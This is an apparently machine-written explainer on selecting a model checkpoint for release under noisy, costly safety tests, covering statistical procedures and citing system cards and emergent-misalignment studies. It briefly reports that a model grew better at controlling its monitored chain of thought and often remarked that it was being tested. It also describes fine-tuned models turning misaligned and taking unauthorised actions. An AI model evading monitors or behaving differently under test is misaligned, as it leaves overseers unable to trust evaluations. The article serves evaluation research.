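# Choosing Which Model Checkpoint to Deploy When Safety Tests Are Costly and Noisy

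## The decision and the candidates

Checkpoint selection is choosing, at or near the end of training, which saved version of a machine-learning model to deploy. The developer of a large language model wants the version that performs best, but must not release one that helps with harmful requests or takes unauthorised actions more often than the developer has decided to tolerate. The developer can't see either property in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it has to run the model on test questions and tasks. This takes time and money, and the results vary from one batch of tests to the next. Some mistakes are discovered only after release. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, days after releasing it.

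### Where the candidates come from

Training changes the weights in many small steps, and engineers save a copy at intervals. Each copy is a checkpoint (Anthropic's word is "snapshot"). A run also depends on a random seed, a number that fixes the order of the training examples and other chance elements, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds end at different weights. Developers also vary the recipe, for instance by changing the proportions of code, conversation and refusals in the training data. They may then train a finished model further on narrower data, which produces a fine-tune. Three data mixes, four seeds and ten checkpoints from each run make 120 versions. A candidate is any version the developer could deploy. Laboratories also keep "helpful-only" versions, which are not candidates. Their safety training is left out or removed so that the laboratory can find out what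 a model could do if it never refused.

Checkpoints from one training effort can differ in ways that matter for safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on testing published with the model, notes that some checkpoints did better on tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, while others did better on hacking or autonomous work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, during reinforcement learning, the model became better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning text that OpenAI monitors for misbehaviour. Later checkpoints were therefore harder to monitor in this respect.

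### What testing costs

A single test question is cheap to run. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a piece of text usually shorter than a word. If a harmful request takes 500 tokens and the reply takes 1,000, one test costs 4.4 cents and a thousand cost $44, excluding the cost of grading the answers.

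A longer safety test, in which the model works as an agent, can cost as much as several hundred single questions. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured average costs per task on its general capability index of $26.54 for Claude Fable 5.2, $4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and $1.01 for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra and Fable have the same list price per token, so most of the gap between them presumably comes from how much text each model processes. At these averages, a thousand tasks for each of eight candidates would cost about $8,000 with a model like Sol, $32,000 with one like Astra and $212,000 with one like Fable. These are prices for capability tasks, and a developer running its own model pays for computing time rather than the list price, so they indicate only the order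 of magnitude for a safety test.

Rare failures take even more tasks to measure. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with the new model, using simulated tools, and had an automated monitor grade the misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 34 tasks at the second-highest severity or above, a rate of 0.063%, compared with 73 for the predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of only a thousand tasks would often have failed to separate the two, because a model with Astra's rate would have shown no flags that serious about 53% of the time, and one with Sol's rate about 26% of the time. Each replay covered only the last turn of an existing conversation, so it was probably cheaper than a full agent task, but running the same number of tasks on each of eight candidates at $4 apiece would cost about $1.7 million.

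Time and expert labour are even scarcer. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, including two days of fast access to a checkpoint whose reasoning it could read. Apollo considered the model's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence, because the testing period was short and the model often remarked that it was being tested. Testing eight candidates one after another on the same terms would take 24 days. Some evaluations also need people at every step. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's description of a biology exercise with 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Most of them judged that they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model. Developers are unlikely to assemble a new group like this for every checkpoint.

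### What laboratories disclose about their snapshots

The leading laboratories test more than one version of a model. Anthropic's fullest account is in the February system card for Opus 4.6. The company tested several safety-trained snapshots, several helpful-only ones and the final release candidate, and it sampled from each snapshot more than once on agent tasks. It then pooled the results, so its capability assessment included every score from every snapshot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, describes the same practice in general terms. The company evaluates multiple snapshots and bases its judgement of risk on the "production release candidates" and on trends during training.

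Pooling is a cautious way to judge whether any version of the model could be dangerous, but it is of little use for choosing between versions. If one snapshot is strongest in biology and another in hacking, the pooled profile matches neither. To choose between them, a developer needs each candidate's own score on each test.

Published results mostly cover the checkpoint chosen for deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports evaluations of the final snapshots unless it states otherwise, although outside testers received different iterations of the model, with and without harmlessness training. The two products share the same weights but have different safeguards, so each product is a checkpoint plus a set of filters. Little seems to have changed since then, as Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the training summary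 in the November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and those in earlier cards.

A developer may also put a version into use internally well before the public release. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a 24-hour alignment review, which the company held for the first time before letting staff use an early version widely. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, again has a chapter on internal deployment. Each decision to allow internal use is about a particular checkpoint, and the developer makes it with less time and fewer test results than the final release decision.

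Neither Anthropic's account of the release decision for Opus 4.6 nor OpenAI's chapters on Astra's training and internal deployment give a criterion for choosing one release candidate over another, the number of candidates, or the likelihood of choosing wrongly. Anthropic's account does name the people who set the level of protection (its Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive) and the evidence they used. The laboratories may well have selection rules, but outsiders cannot check them, or tell how much of a good published score comes from the model's quality and how much from luck in choosing among several candidates.

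### The problem stated formally

Number the candidates *i* = 1, …, *k*. Candidate *i* has a true capability μ_i, for instance the share of tasks it would complete if the developer could test it for ever. It also has a true failure rate p_iℓ on each safety test ℓ = 1, …, *m*, and for each test the developer sets a safety limit h_ℓ, the highest true failure rate it will accept. The problem is then:

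maximise μ_i over the candidates *i*, subject to p_iℓ ≤ h_ℓ for every safety test ℓ.

A candidate is feasible if it is within every limit. If none is feasible, the right answer is to release nothing. The choice is hard only because μ and p are unknown. Each run of a test yields one noisy observation, either success or failure.

Under these limits, the developer rejects any candidate that exceeds one, however capable it is, and gives no credit for being safer than the limits require. A developer who values that extra safety has to set stricter limits or add safety to the objective. With a weighted score, the developer would instead subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from capability and pick the candidate with the highest total, so enough extra capability could make up for any failure rate.

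The statistics of this kind of choice go back to Robert Bechhofer, an American statistician. The usual method of his day tested whether several treatments had the same average effect, but finding that they differed did not show which one to use. In 1954 Bechhofer had the experimenter fix in advance the smallest lead worth detecting and the probability of selecting the best option when it had at least that lead. He then worked out how many observations of each option this required. Researchers in computer simulation later took up the approach, which became known as ranking and selection, to compare designs for factories, queues and stock systems. In simulation, each new observation requires another run of a program, and researchers can choose what to sample next after each run. From about 2010 they developed constrained versions, in which the winner must also keep secondary measures, such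 as waiting time or the risk of running out of stock, within set bounds. These methods suit the choice between checkpoints because the list is finite and the developer can pay to test any checkpoint again. The data fit less well, because much of the classical theory assumes normally distributed observations, whereas a safety test returns a yes or a no, and the "yes" is often rare.

### An example with eight checkpoints

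In an invented example, a developer has eight checkpoints, A to H, saved in that order during one fine-tuning run. One safety test measures harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a checkpoint helps with, and the limit is 5%. The other measures unauthorised actions, the share of agent tasks in which a checkpoint does something it had no permission to do, and the limit is 2%. Capability is the share of ordinary tasks that a checkpoint completes. The true values are as follows.

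| Checkpoint | Harmful compliance (limit 5%) | Unauthorised actions (limit 2%) | Task success | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.2% | 50% | yes |
| B | 0.5% | 0.2% | 55% | yes |
| C | 1% | 0.3% | 59% | yes |
| D | 1.3% | 0.5% | 62% | yes |
| E | 2% | 0.6% | 64% | yes |
| F | 3% | 1% | 65% | yes |
| G | 6% | 2.5% | 66% | no |
| H | 10% | 4% | 66% | no |

F is the best feasible candidate, but the developer does not know this because it sees only test results that scatter around the values in the table. Releasing E instead of F lowers task success by one percentage point, while releasing G raises it by one point but breaks both limits.

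In the example, capability and failure rates rise together, but real models do not always follow this pattern. By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-6 Astra was both more capable and better aligned than its predecessor. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 beat its predecessor on most capability tests, but Anthropic reports that it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. These comparisons are between successive models, so they are only indirect evidence about checkpoints from one training run. The formal problem does not assume any particular pattern, but the choice is harder when capability and failure rates rise together, because the most capable candidates then have failure rates close to the limit or just above it.

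Suppose the developer sends F 200 harmful requests. The share that F helps with is the sample mean, which is the developer's estimate of the true rate. If the true rate is 3%, F will help with six of the 200 on average, but it may help with three in one batch and nine in the next. The variance measures the spread of single outcomes as their average squared distance from the mean. For a yes-or-no outcome with true rate *p*, it equals *p*(1 − *p*). The standard error is the typical distance between the sample mean and the true rate. For *n* tests, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, or 1.2 percentage points for F. Halving it takes four times as many tests, or 800 requests.

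That formula assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that once the true rate is known, the outcome of one test gives no information about the outcome of another. Ten rewordings of the same request are not independent. A model that helps with one will probably help with most of the others, so the developer learns little more from all ten than from one.

Suppose the developer runs 200 independent tests of each kind and follows the obvious rule of passing a checkpoint if both measured rates are at or below their limits. F exceeds at least one limit about 9% of the time, and the developer then loses a feasible candidate by declaring it infeasible, which is a false rejection. G passes about 15% of the time. This is a false acceptance, because G is infeasible, and it sends G on to the capability comparison, where it has a slight edge over F.

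The comparison is noisy as well. With 1,000 ordinary tasks each, the difference between the measured success rates of E and F has a standard error of 2.1 points, twice the true gap between them. The developer would need about 18,000 tasks per checkpoint to reduce the standard error to half a point. It may reasonably decide that detecting a one-point gap is not worth the expense, which amounts to setting a tolerance.

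The developer allows a total error, written α, of 5%. Total error is the probability that the procedure's guarantee fails anywhere, whether in one of the sixteen pass-or-fail decisions (eight checkpoints, two safety tests each) or in the choice among the checkpoints that pass. The confidence level is the remaining 95%. It means that if the procedure were repeated many times with fresh tests, the guarantee would hold in at least 95% of the repetitions. It does not mean that the checkpoint chosen on one occasion has a 95% chance of being safe. The rule of 200 tests falls far short of this standard, since its chance of passing G is by itself three times the allowed total error.

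## Stating a safety requirement that can be tested

The developer with eight checkpoints wants harmful compliance to be at most 5%, but no finite test can enforce that exactly. If a checkpoint passes when it gives at most ten harmful replies to 200 requests, one with a true rate of 4.9% passes about 61% of the time and one with a true rate of 5.1% about 56%, although only the first is feasible. More requests would separate them better, but for any fixed number, the chance of passing changes smoothly with the true rate. A promise to be right 95% of the time would require that chance to drop from 95% to 5% exactly at the limit.

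Running the test until the evidence is clear doesn't solve the problem. *Feasibility Determination for Subjective Probability Constraints* (Kim, Andradóttir and colleagues, 2026) compares a candidate's failures with those of a simulated candidate whose failure rate equals the limit, and stops when one has sufficiently more failures than the other. If the real candidate's failure rate also equals the limit, each is equally likely to accumulate more failures, so after a long run of tests the candidate is as likely to pass as to fail.

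The developer therefore has to state three numbers: the limit, a tolerance around it within which mistakes are acceptable, and the probability of error it will accept outside that tolerance.

### Three zones around the limit

Zhou, Andradóttir and Kim (2023), in *Selection of the Best in the Presence of Subjective Stochastic Constraints*, describe the tolerance as the amount by which the decision maker is willing to be off the limit. For a limit *h* and a tolerance ε, a candidate's true failure rate *p* falls into one of three zones:

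- desirable, if *p* ≤ *h* − ε;
- acceptable, if *p* lies between *h* − ε and *h* + ε;
- unacceptable, if *p* ≥ *h* + ε.

A decision is correct if it passes a desirable candidate or rejects an unacceptable one. Either decision is correct for an acceptable candidate. When there are several limits, a candidate is desirable overall only if it is desirable on every test, and unacceptable overall if it is unacceptable on any test. The total error counts only decisions that are wrong by this definition.

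The technical term "acceptable" is unfortunate for safety work because an acceptable checkpoint can still break the limit. With a limit of 5% and a tolerance of one percentage point, for example, a checkpoint at 5.9% is acceptable. A smaller tolerance narrows the acceptable range but requires more tests. *Indifference-Zone Relaxation Procedures for Finding Feasible Systems* (2025) describes a procedure that begins with two checks at a looser tolerance and moves to the tighter one only if they disagree, so candidates far from the limit need fewer tests.

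### Differences and odds ratios

A tolerance measured as a difference works badly for rare failures. If the limit is 2% and the tolerance is two percentage points, only a checkpoint that never fails counts as desirable. A tolerance of half a point suits a 2% limit better but would be needlessly strict for a 40% limit.

Kim and colleagues use an odds ratio instead. The odds of a failure are *p*/(1 − *p*), the number of failures per success, so a rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The developer picks an odds ratio θ greater than 1. A candidate is desirable if its odds of failure are at most the limit's odds divided by θ, and unacceptable if they are at least the limit's odds multiplied by θ. In terms of rates, the two edges of the acceptable zone are

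lower edge = *h* / (*h* + θ(1 − *h*)), upper edge = θ*h* / (1 + (θ − 1)*h*).

Both edges lie between 0 and 1, and the zone narrows as the limit approaches 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with θ = 1.2. A rate of 50% has to rise to 54.5% before the difference counts, while a rate of 10% has to rise only to 11.8%. They consider this an advantage because a rate already close to zero is harder to lower. For small rates, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates, so θ = 2 puts the edges at roughly half the limit and twice the limit.

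With a limit of 5% and θ = 2, this wide zone runs from 0.05/1.95, or 2.56%, to 0.10/1.05, or 9.52%. A procedure with these settings can pass a checkpoint that helps with 9% of harmful requests and still meet its guarantee. Both of checkpoint G's failure rates, 6% and 2.5%, are within their acceptable zones, so the 95% guarantee gives the developer no protection against G.

### Moving the working limit

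The developer can fix this by running the procedure with a stricter working limit, chosen so that the unacceptable zone begins at the real limit. Halving the odds of 1 to 19 gives 1 to 38, a rate of 1/39, or 2.56%. If the developer uses 2.56% as the working limit and keeps θ = 2, the zones for harmful compliance change as follows.

| Zone | Working limit 5% | Working limit 2.56% |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | up to 2.56%: A, B, C, D, E | up to 1.30%: A, B, C |
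| Acceptable | 2.56% to 9.52%: F, G | 1.30% to 5%: D (on the edge), E, F |
| Unacceptable | from 9.52%: H | from 5%: G, H |

The same calculation turns the 2% limit on unauthorised actions into a working limit of 1.01%. The guarantee now covers rejecting both G and H. In exchange, it allows the procedure to reject F, the best feasible checkpoint, because F is in the acceptable zone. To guarantee keeping F and rejecting every checkpoint at 5% or above, the developer would need an odds ratio of about 1.3, which would put the working limit just under 4% and require many more tests.

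It is easier to choose the two edges first and derive the working limit from them. Zhou and colleagues recommend setting the limit and tolerance according to which error matters more. In their example, a manager who wants to keep every policy that costs less than $105 and eliminate every policy that costs more than $110 should enter a limit of $107.50 and a tolerance of $2.50. For a safety test, the upper edge is the failure rate at which the developer must not release a checkpoint, and the lower edge is the rate at which rejecting one would be a real waste. With odds ratios, θ is the square root of the ratio of the upper edge's odds to the lower edge's odds.

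### The burden of proof

The developer's placement of the acceptable zone determines the burden of proof. If the whole zone lies below the real limit, as in the repair, only clearly safe candidates pass reliably. If the zone lies above the limit, only clearly unsafe candidates fail reliably.

In a small test, the two presumptions lead to opposite results. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the developer sends 20 harmful requests and wants 95% confidence. If it presumes the checkpoint is safe, it rejects only when four or more requests succeed. Rejecting at three would be wrong too often, because a checkpoint exactly at the limit would produce three or more successes about 8% of the time. With the cutoff at four, a checkpoint with a true rate of 10%, twice the limit, passes 87% of the time. If the developer presumes the checkpoint is dangerous, it can't pass even one that refuses all 20 requests,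 because a checkpoint with a 5% failure rate would do the same 36% of the time.

The presumption of danger seems right for a release decision, mainly because of the developer's incentives. The developer chooses how much to test, and under a presumption of safety it can pass more candidates by testing less. Under a presumption of danger, a lack of evidence counts against the candidate, so the developer has a reason to test more. The objection is that ruling out very rare failures may take an impractical number of tests, and rejecting every candidate leaves the old model in service. The old model may be worse. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced fewer than half as many serious flags as its predecessor. This is a good reason to compare a candidate with the model it would replace, but it doesn't justify treating an inconclusive test as a pass.

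An experiment with saved checkpoints shows how much this choice matters. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned 12 open models, most with two random seeds, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained a matching copy of each on secure code. To measure alignment, they gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what it would do after a betrayal, and collected three completions of each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each model's 720 completions from 0 to 10, with 10 as fully aligned.

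By the end of training, seven of the 23 model-and-seed combinations scored significantly lower than their secure-code copies. The researchers had saved about eight checkpoints during training. For each of the seven, they defined the safe checkpoint as the latest one whose score did not differ significantly from the secure-code copy's, meaning a p-value of 0.05 or more. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really none.) They then measured how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had learned by that checkpoint.

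| Model | Seed | Alignment gap at the end (points out of 10) | Latest "safe" step (of 40) | Skill retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |

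The chosen checkpoints kept 93% of the skill on average, and five of the seven kept at least 90%. This is good evidence that checkpoint selection is worthwhile, since the models mostly learned the task before their alignment fell. In DeepSeek-V3.1 with seed 100, for instance, the gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply.

But the rule presumes safety, and a difference can fail to reach significance either because it is small or because the measurement is poor. At the end of training, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 100 had a gap of 1.34 points with a p-value of 0.205, so Schreiber and Goldstein counted it as not misaligned. Qwen3-235B with the same seed had a smaller gap of 1.02 points, but they counted it as misaligned because its p-value was below 0.001. The p-value for DeepSeek implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.7 to 3.4 points, so the data are compatible with no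 harm and with a gap larger than the 3.06 points in the first row of the table.

Going back through the checkpoints adds to the problem, because the search stops at the first non-significant result. If a test detects a real loss of alignment 80% of the time and a run contains three damaged checkpoints, there is a 49% chance that the test misses at least one, assuming independent results. A researcher who used fewer prompts would also judge later checkpoints "safe".

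A rule that puts the burden of proof on the checkpoint would set the largest tolerable gap, or margin, in advance and require the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below it. Medical statisticians do this in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the old one. With a margin of one point and a one-sided 95% bound, this rule would separate two checkpoints that the original rule put in the same category. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with seed 100 would pass, because its gap was 0.22 points and its upper bound was about 0.6. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 100 would fail, because its upper bound was about 3.1.

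### What the limit applies to

Schreiber and Goldstein's test compares average scores, which can hide rare, severe failures. A model that scores 9 on every answer has the same average as one that scores 10 on nine answers out of ten and 0 on the tenth. In the GPT-4o part of their study, the version trained on insecure code averaged 84 out of 100 on eight open-ended questions, against 96 for the version trained on secure code. The insecure-code version looks somewhat worse on average, but 7.5% of its answers were clearly misaligned, compared with 0.2% for the secure-code version.

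For the open models, the researchers found emergent misalignment in the same seven of 23 cases whether they used average scores or the share of answers scoring below 3. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, the two definitions gave different results in one case. A limit on the probability of failure is still the better choice where a single bad answer is enough to cause harm. It also requires the developer to define what counts as a failure, and it matches the yes-or-no data that most safety tests produce.

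However, one failure rate is rarely enough. The same study measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Of the 15 cases with a significant loss of alignment or truthfulness, only five showed both. Testing alignment alone would have missed eight cases, and testing truthfulness alone would have missed two. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 200, the last safe checkpoint was at step 36 on alignment, with 98.5% of the skill, but at step 3 on truthfulness. A developer who required both would have had to deploy a checkpoint with at most 5.9% of the skill.

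Test conditions matter too. When the researchers told an early-stopped Qwen3-235B to be malicious, evil or insecure, 43–48% of its answers were misaligned. This was close to the 52–53% of the fully trained version and well above the 21–27% of the secure-code copy. A requirement that covers deliberate misuse therefore needs its own limit and test.

Even if each kind of failure has a low limit, the chance of at least one failure in a task can be high. If a model may do one forbidden thing in 5% of tasks and another in 2%, it may do at least one of them in up to 7%. With twenty kinds of failure, each limited to 1%, the total could reach 20%. A developer that cares about the chance of any failure in a task should set a limit on that chance too. Separate limits are still useful when failures differ in severity, because a joint limit alone would allow a candidate to have more grave failures as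 long as it had fewer minor ones.

### Absolute and relative limits

A 5% limit on the failure rate is absolute. A relative limit would let a candidate fail, for example, at most one percentage point more often than the model now in service. Relative limits make sense when the score is hard to interpret. If a grader is too harsh, it is probably too harsh on both models, so some of the error cancels out. The comparison also measures what the release would change for users.

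A relative limit can pass an unsafe checkpoint if the model it is compared with is also unsafe. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that their method can hide damage from the secure-code training itself. In their tests with adversarial prompts, the secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 22% of the time at baseline, so a checkpoint could match it and still be unfit for release. Small allowances also accumulate. If each release may be one percentage point worse than the last, a failure rate of 1% can rise to 11% in ten releases without violating the limit.

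The developer can avoid this drift by setting an absolute ceiling as well, or by always comparing with one fixed reference model. A relative limit takes more data to test than an absolute one, because both models' failure rates are uncertain. If the two models have similar rates and the developer tests them independently, the measured difference has about twice the variance of either measured rate.

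### Keeping the limit above the noise

Even a well-behaved model will fail some tests, because the grader makes a mistake or the model gives an odd answer. A limit below this background rate, called the noise floor, would reject every candidate. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, faced this problem when they built a monitor that predicts misalignment from a model's internal activity. To train and check the monitor, they needed to label each checkpoint as dangerous or safe. They asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions, had GPT-4o grade the answers, and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the gradable answers were misaligned.

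They put the noise floor at about 1.4%, which is one answer in 72, and the start of conspicuous misalignment at about 8%. To choose a cutoff between the two, they tried several values on data set aside for calibration. A cutoff of 5% gave the monitor a marginally better overall score than 6% did (93.6% against 93.4%), but they chose 6% because the monitor then missed fewer of the dangerous checkpoints (8.4% against 16.0%).

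This is a sensible way to label checkpoints for research but would be a poor way to set a release limit. The researchers picked the cutoff partly because their monitor worked well there, while a release limit should depend on how much harm the developer will tolerate. The labels are also uncertain near the cutoff. If all 72 answers are gradable, "more than 6%" means five or more misaligned answers. A checkpoint with a true rate of 8% would be labeled "safe" 31% of the time, and one with a true rate of 4% would be labeled "dangerous" 16% of the time.

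The monitor's mistakes were also close to the line. In a further experiment on advice about extreme sports, Nghiem and colleagues found that all six dangerous checkpoints the monitor missed had measured rates between 6.06% and 8.33%. Setting a tolerance means accepting in advance that errors will be common in this region. If a developer considers 8% intolerable, it has to lower the working limit enough to put 8% in the unacceptable zone, while keeping the limit far enough above the noise floor for good candidates to pass. If it can't do both, it needs a less noisy test.

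### When no candidate passes

Sometimes every candidate fails. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated their experiment with reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, and all 12 models became misaligned. They found no safe checkpoint for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. The other 11 models had safe checkpoints only within the first four steps. On average, those checkpoints had achieved 39% of the total improvement in training loss, the error that training reduces.

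A developer in this position will be tempted to relax the limit. If it does so after seeing the results, the limit no longer constrains the choice, because some limit would let the best candidate through whatever it scored. *Structured Stochastic Representations of Integrated Dynamic Strategies* (2026), a paper on decisions under uncertainty, allows different thresholds for different operating circumstances, but only from a finite set that the decision maker has declared. It rules out choosing another threshold afterwards just to let a candidate pass.

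Simulation researchers call limits that the decision maker is willing to relax "subjective constraints". *Finding Feasible Systems for Subjective Constraints Using Recycled Observations* (2022) introduced them to ranking and selection, with a procedure that reuses the same observations for every limit and gives one guarantee for all the decisions together. Zhou and colleagues extended the idea to choosing the best candidate. The decision maker ranks combinations of limits, and the procedure looks for the best candidate under the highest-ranked combination that any candidate can meet. In their stock-control example, the manager first wants a shortage probability of at most 1% and a cost of at most $100. If no candidate qualifies, the manager raises the cost limit to $105 and then $110. If there is still none, the manager accepts a shortage probability of up to 5% and returns the cost limit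 to $100.

A model developer could allow each fallback set of limits only for a narrower release. For general release, the limits might be 5% for harmful compliance and 2% for unauthorised actions. They might be 8% and 2% for a release restricted to vetted customers, whose misuse is less likely and easier to trace. The developer would then accept more harmful compliance only when fewer people can use the model, and would have decided this before knowing which checkpoint would benefit.

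Kim and colleagues advise that the first round of testing include every limit that might be needed. Their proof covers all these limits, and the error allowance doesn't have to shrink further once a test has more than two. They also describe ways to add limits later while reusing the earlier results. They don't prove that these methods work, though the methods did work in their experiments. The experiments did not include a developer who keeps relaxing the limit until a checkpoint passes.

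The last entry on the list should be to deploy nothing. Zhou and colleagues count "no feasible system" as a correct selection when no candidate is desirable under any listed combination. The developer then usually keeps the current model in service while changing the training recipe or going back to an earlier checkpoint. If the current model breaks the same limits, keeping it is also a decision to deploy an infeasible model, so the developer should restrict or withdraw it.

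## Measuring the noise before spending the budget

After setting its limits and tolerances, the developer needs to know how much a measured failure rate can differ from the true one, because this determines how many tests it must run. The eight-checkpoint example used the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for the standard error. The formula holds only if every test is a new, independent question and the grader is always right, and real safety tests usually fail to meet both conditions.

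When checkpoint F's measured rate differs between two batches of harmful requests, one batch may have contained more requests that get past F's training. F may also have given different answers to similar requests, because a language model normally picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. The grader, usually another language model, may have misjudged some answers. The training run's random seed and small fluctuations in scores from one saved checkpoint to the next also affect comparisons between F and other checkpoints. Running more tests reduces only some of this noise.

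### Questions and answers

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the noise in testing one model into two parts. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that F helps with request *i*, and let *p* be the average of these probabilities over all the requests the developer could have drawn. Then

total variance *p*(1 − *p*) = average of (*p*ᵢ − *p*)² + average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ).

The first term is the question variance, which exists because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. The second is the response variance, which exists because F can answer one request differently on different occasions. If the developer draws *N* requests and collects *K* answers to each, the variance of the measured rate is

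(question variance + response variance/*K*) / *N*.

Repeating the same requests therefore reduces only the response variance, while drawing new requests reduces both.

F's 3% failure rate could come from very different patterns across requests. If 3% of requests always cause a failure and the rest never do, repeating a request adds no information. If every request causes a failure 3% of the time, repeating one is as informative as trying a new one. In an intermediate case, 6% of requests cause a failure half the time and the rest never do, so the question variance is 0.0141 and the response variance is 0.0150. With 200 requests answered once each, the standard error is then 1.21 percentage points. Answering each request five times lowers it to 0.92 points, but getting one answer to each of 1,000 different requests, which also takes 1,000 answers, lowers it to 0.54.

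A nearly even split like this also follows from Wang's model of question difficulty, in which a language model gets most questions either almost always right or almost always wrong. The split changes with the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, question noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and response noise at 0.8, while the total noise stayed about the same. The developer should test at the temperature it will use in deployment, because a lower temperature can change the failure rate itself.

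Two answers per request are enough to estimate response variance and question variance separately. The response variance is half the share of requests on which exactly one answer fails. Estimating the question variance requires a correction, because the spread of the per-request averages still includes some response noise. When Wang left out this correction on a set of maths problems with five answers each, the estimates for differences between models were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

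### Giving two candidates the same questions

If two candidates answer separate sets of questions, the variances of their scores add up. If they answer the same questions, a hard batch lowers both scores and the difference between them is less noisy. For results with variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

If two checkpoints' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.7, the variance of the difference between them is 0.6σ², compared with 2σ² for uncorrelated scores, so the developer needs only about 30% as many tests for the same precision.

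A correlation of 0.7 may be optimistic when each candidate answers each question only once, because the random variation in their answers is independent. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference was usually close to the variance of one model's score. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, at which sharing tasks halves the number needed. In the eight-checkpoint example, the developer needed about 18,000 tasks per checkpoint to reduce the standard error of the difference between E and F to half a point. With shared tasks, it would need about 9,200 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5,500 at 0.7.

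Averaging several answers to each question raises the correlation. Wang gives the following figures for two typical models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

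Repeats therefore do little to improve the estimate of one candidate's failure rate, but they help rank two similar candidates, because the question noise mostly cancels. Procedures for selecting the most capable candidate can take advantage of this cancellation. It doesn't help establish whether F's failure rate is below the 5% safety limit, which depends only on F's own results. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the correlation between two checkpoints could be quite different on a test where failures are rare.

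### Training seeds and neighbouring checkpoints

A precise measurement of one checkpoint can still be a poor guide to what the same recipe would produce if run again. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They trained it three times, changing only the seed, and the three versions scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They estimated the uncertainty from drawing 1,000 questions at ±3.4 points. If this is a 95% interval, the standard deviation from drawing questions is about 1.7 points, so the seed noise was roughly two and a half times as large.

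Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the 95% interval here is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even so, Kirouane and Petrocheilos dropped five conclusions they had already written down because of the experiment. They calculate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 seeds per recipe, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40.

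The seed affected some measures more than others. All three versions reasoned almost entirely in Greek, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. A developer can't assume that a safety measure is stable across seeds because a capability measure is, or the reverse.

Seed noise does not always exceed question noise by this much. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports that the two were of similar size for models fine-tuned on Nepali written in the Latin alphabet.

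A significant result across test questions doesn't rule out seed noise. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a model whose error rate fell by one percentage point when the training set grew from 2,000 to 2,348 examples, and the interval for that drop excluded zero. Retraining with new seeds gave average error rates between 3.97% and 4.07% for four training-set sizes.

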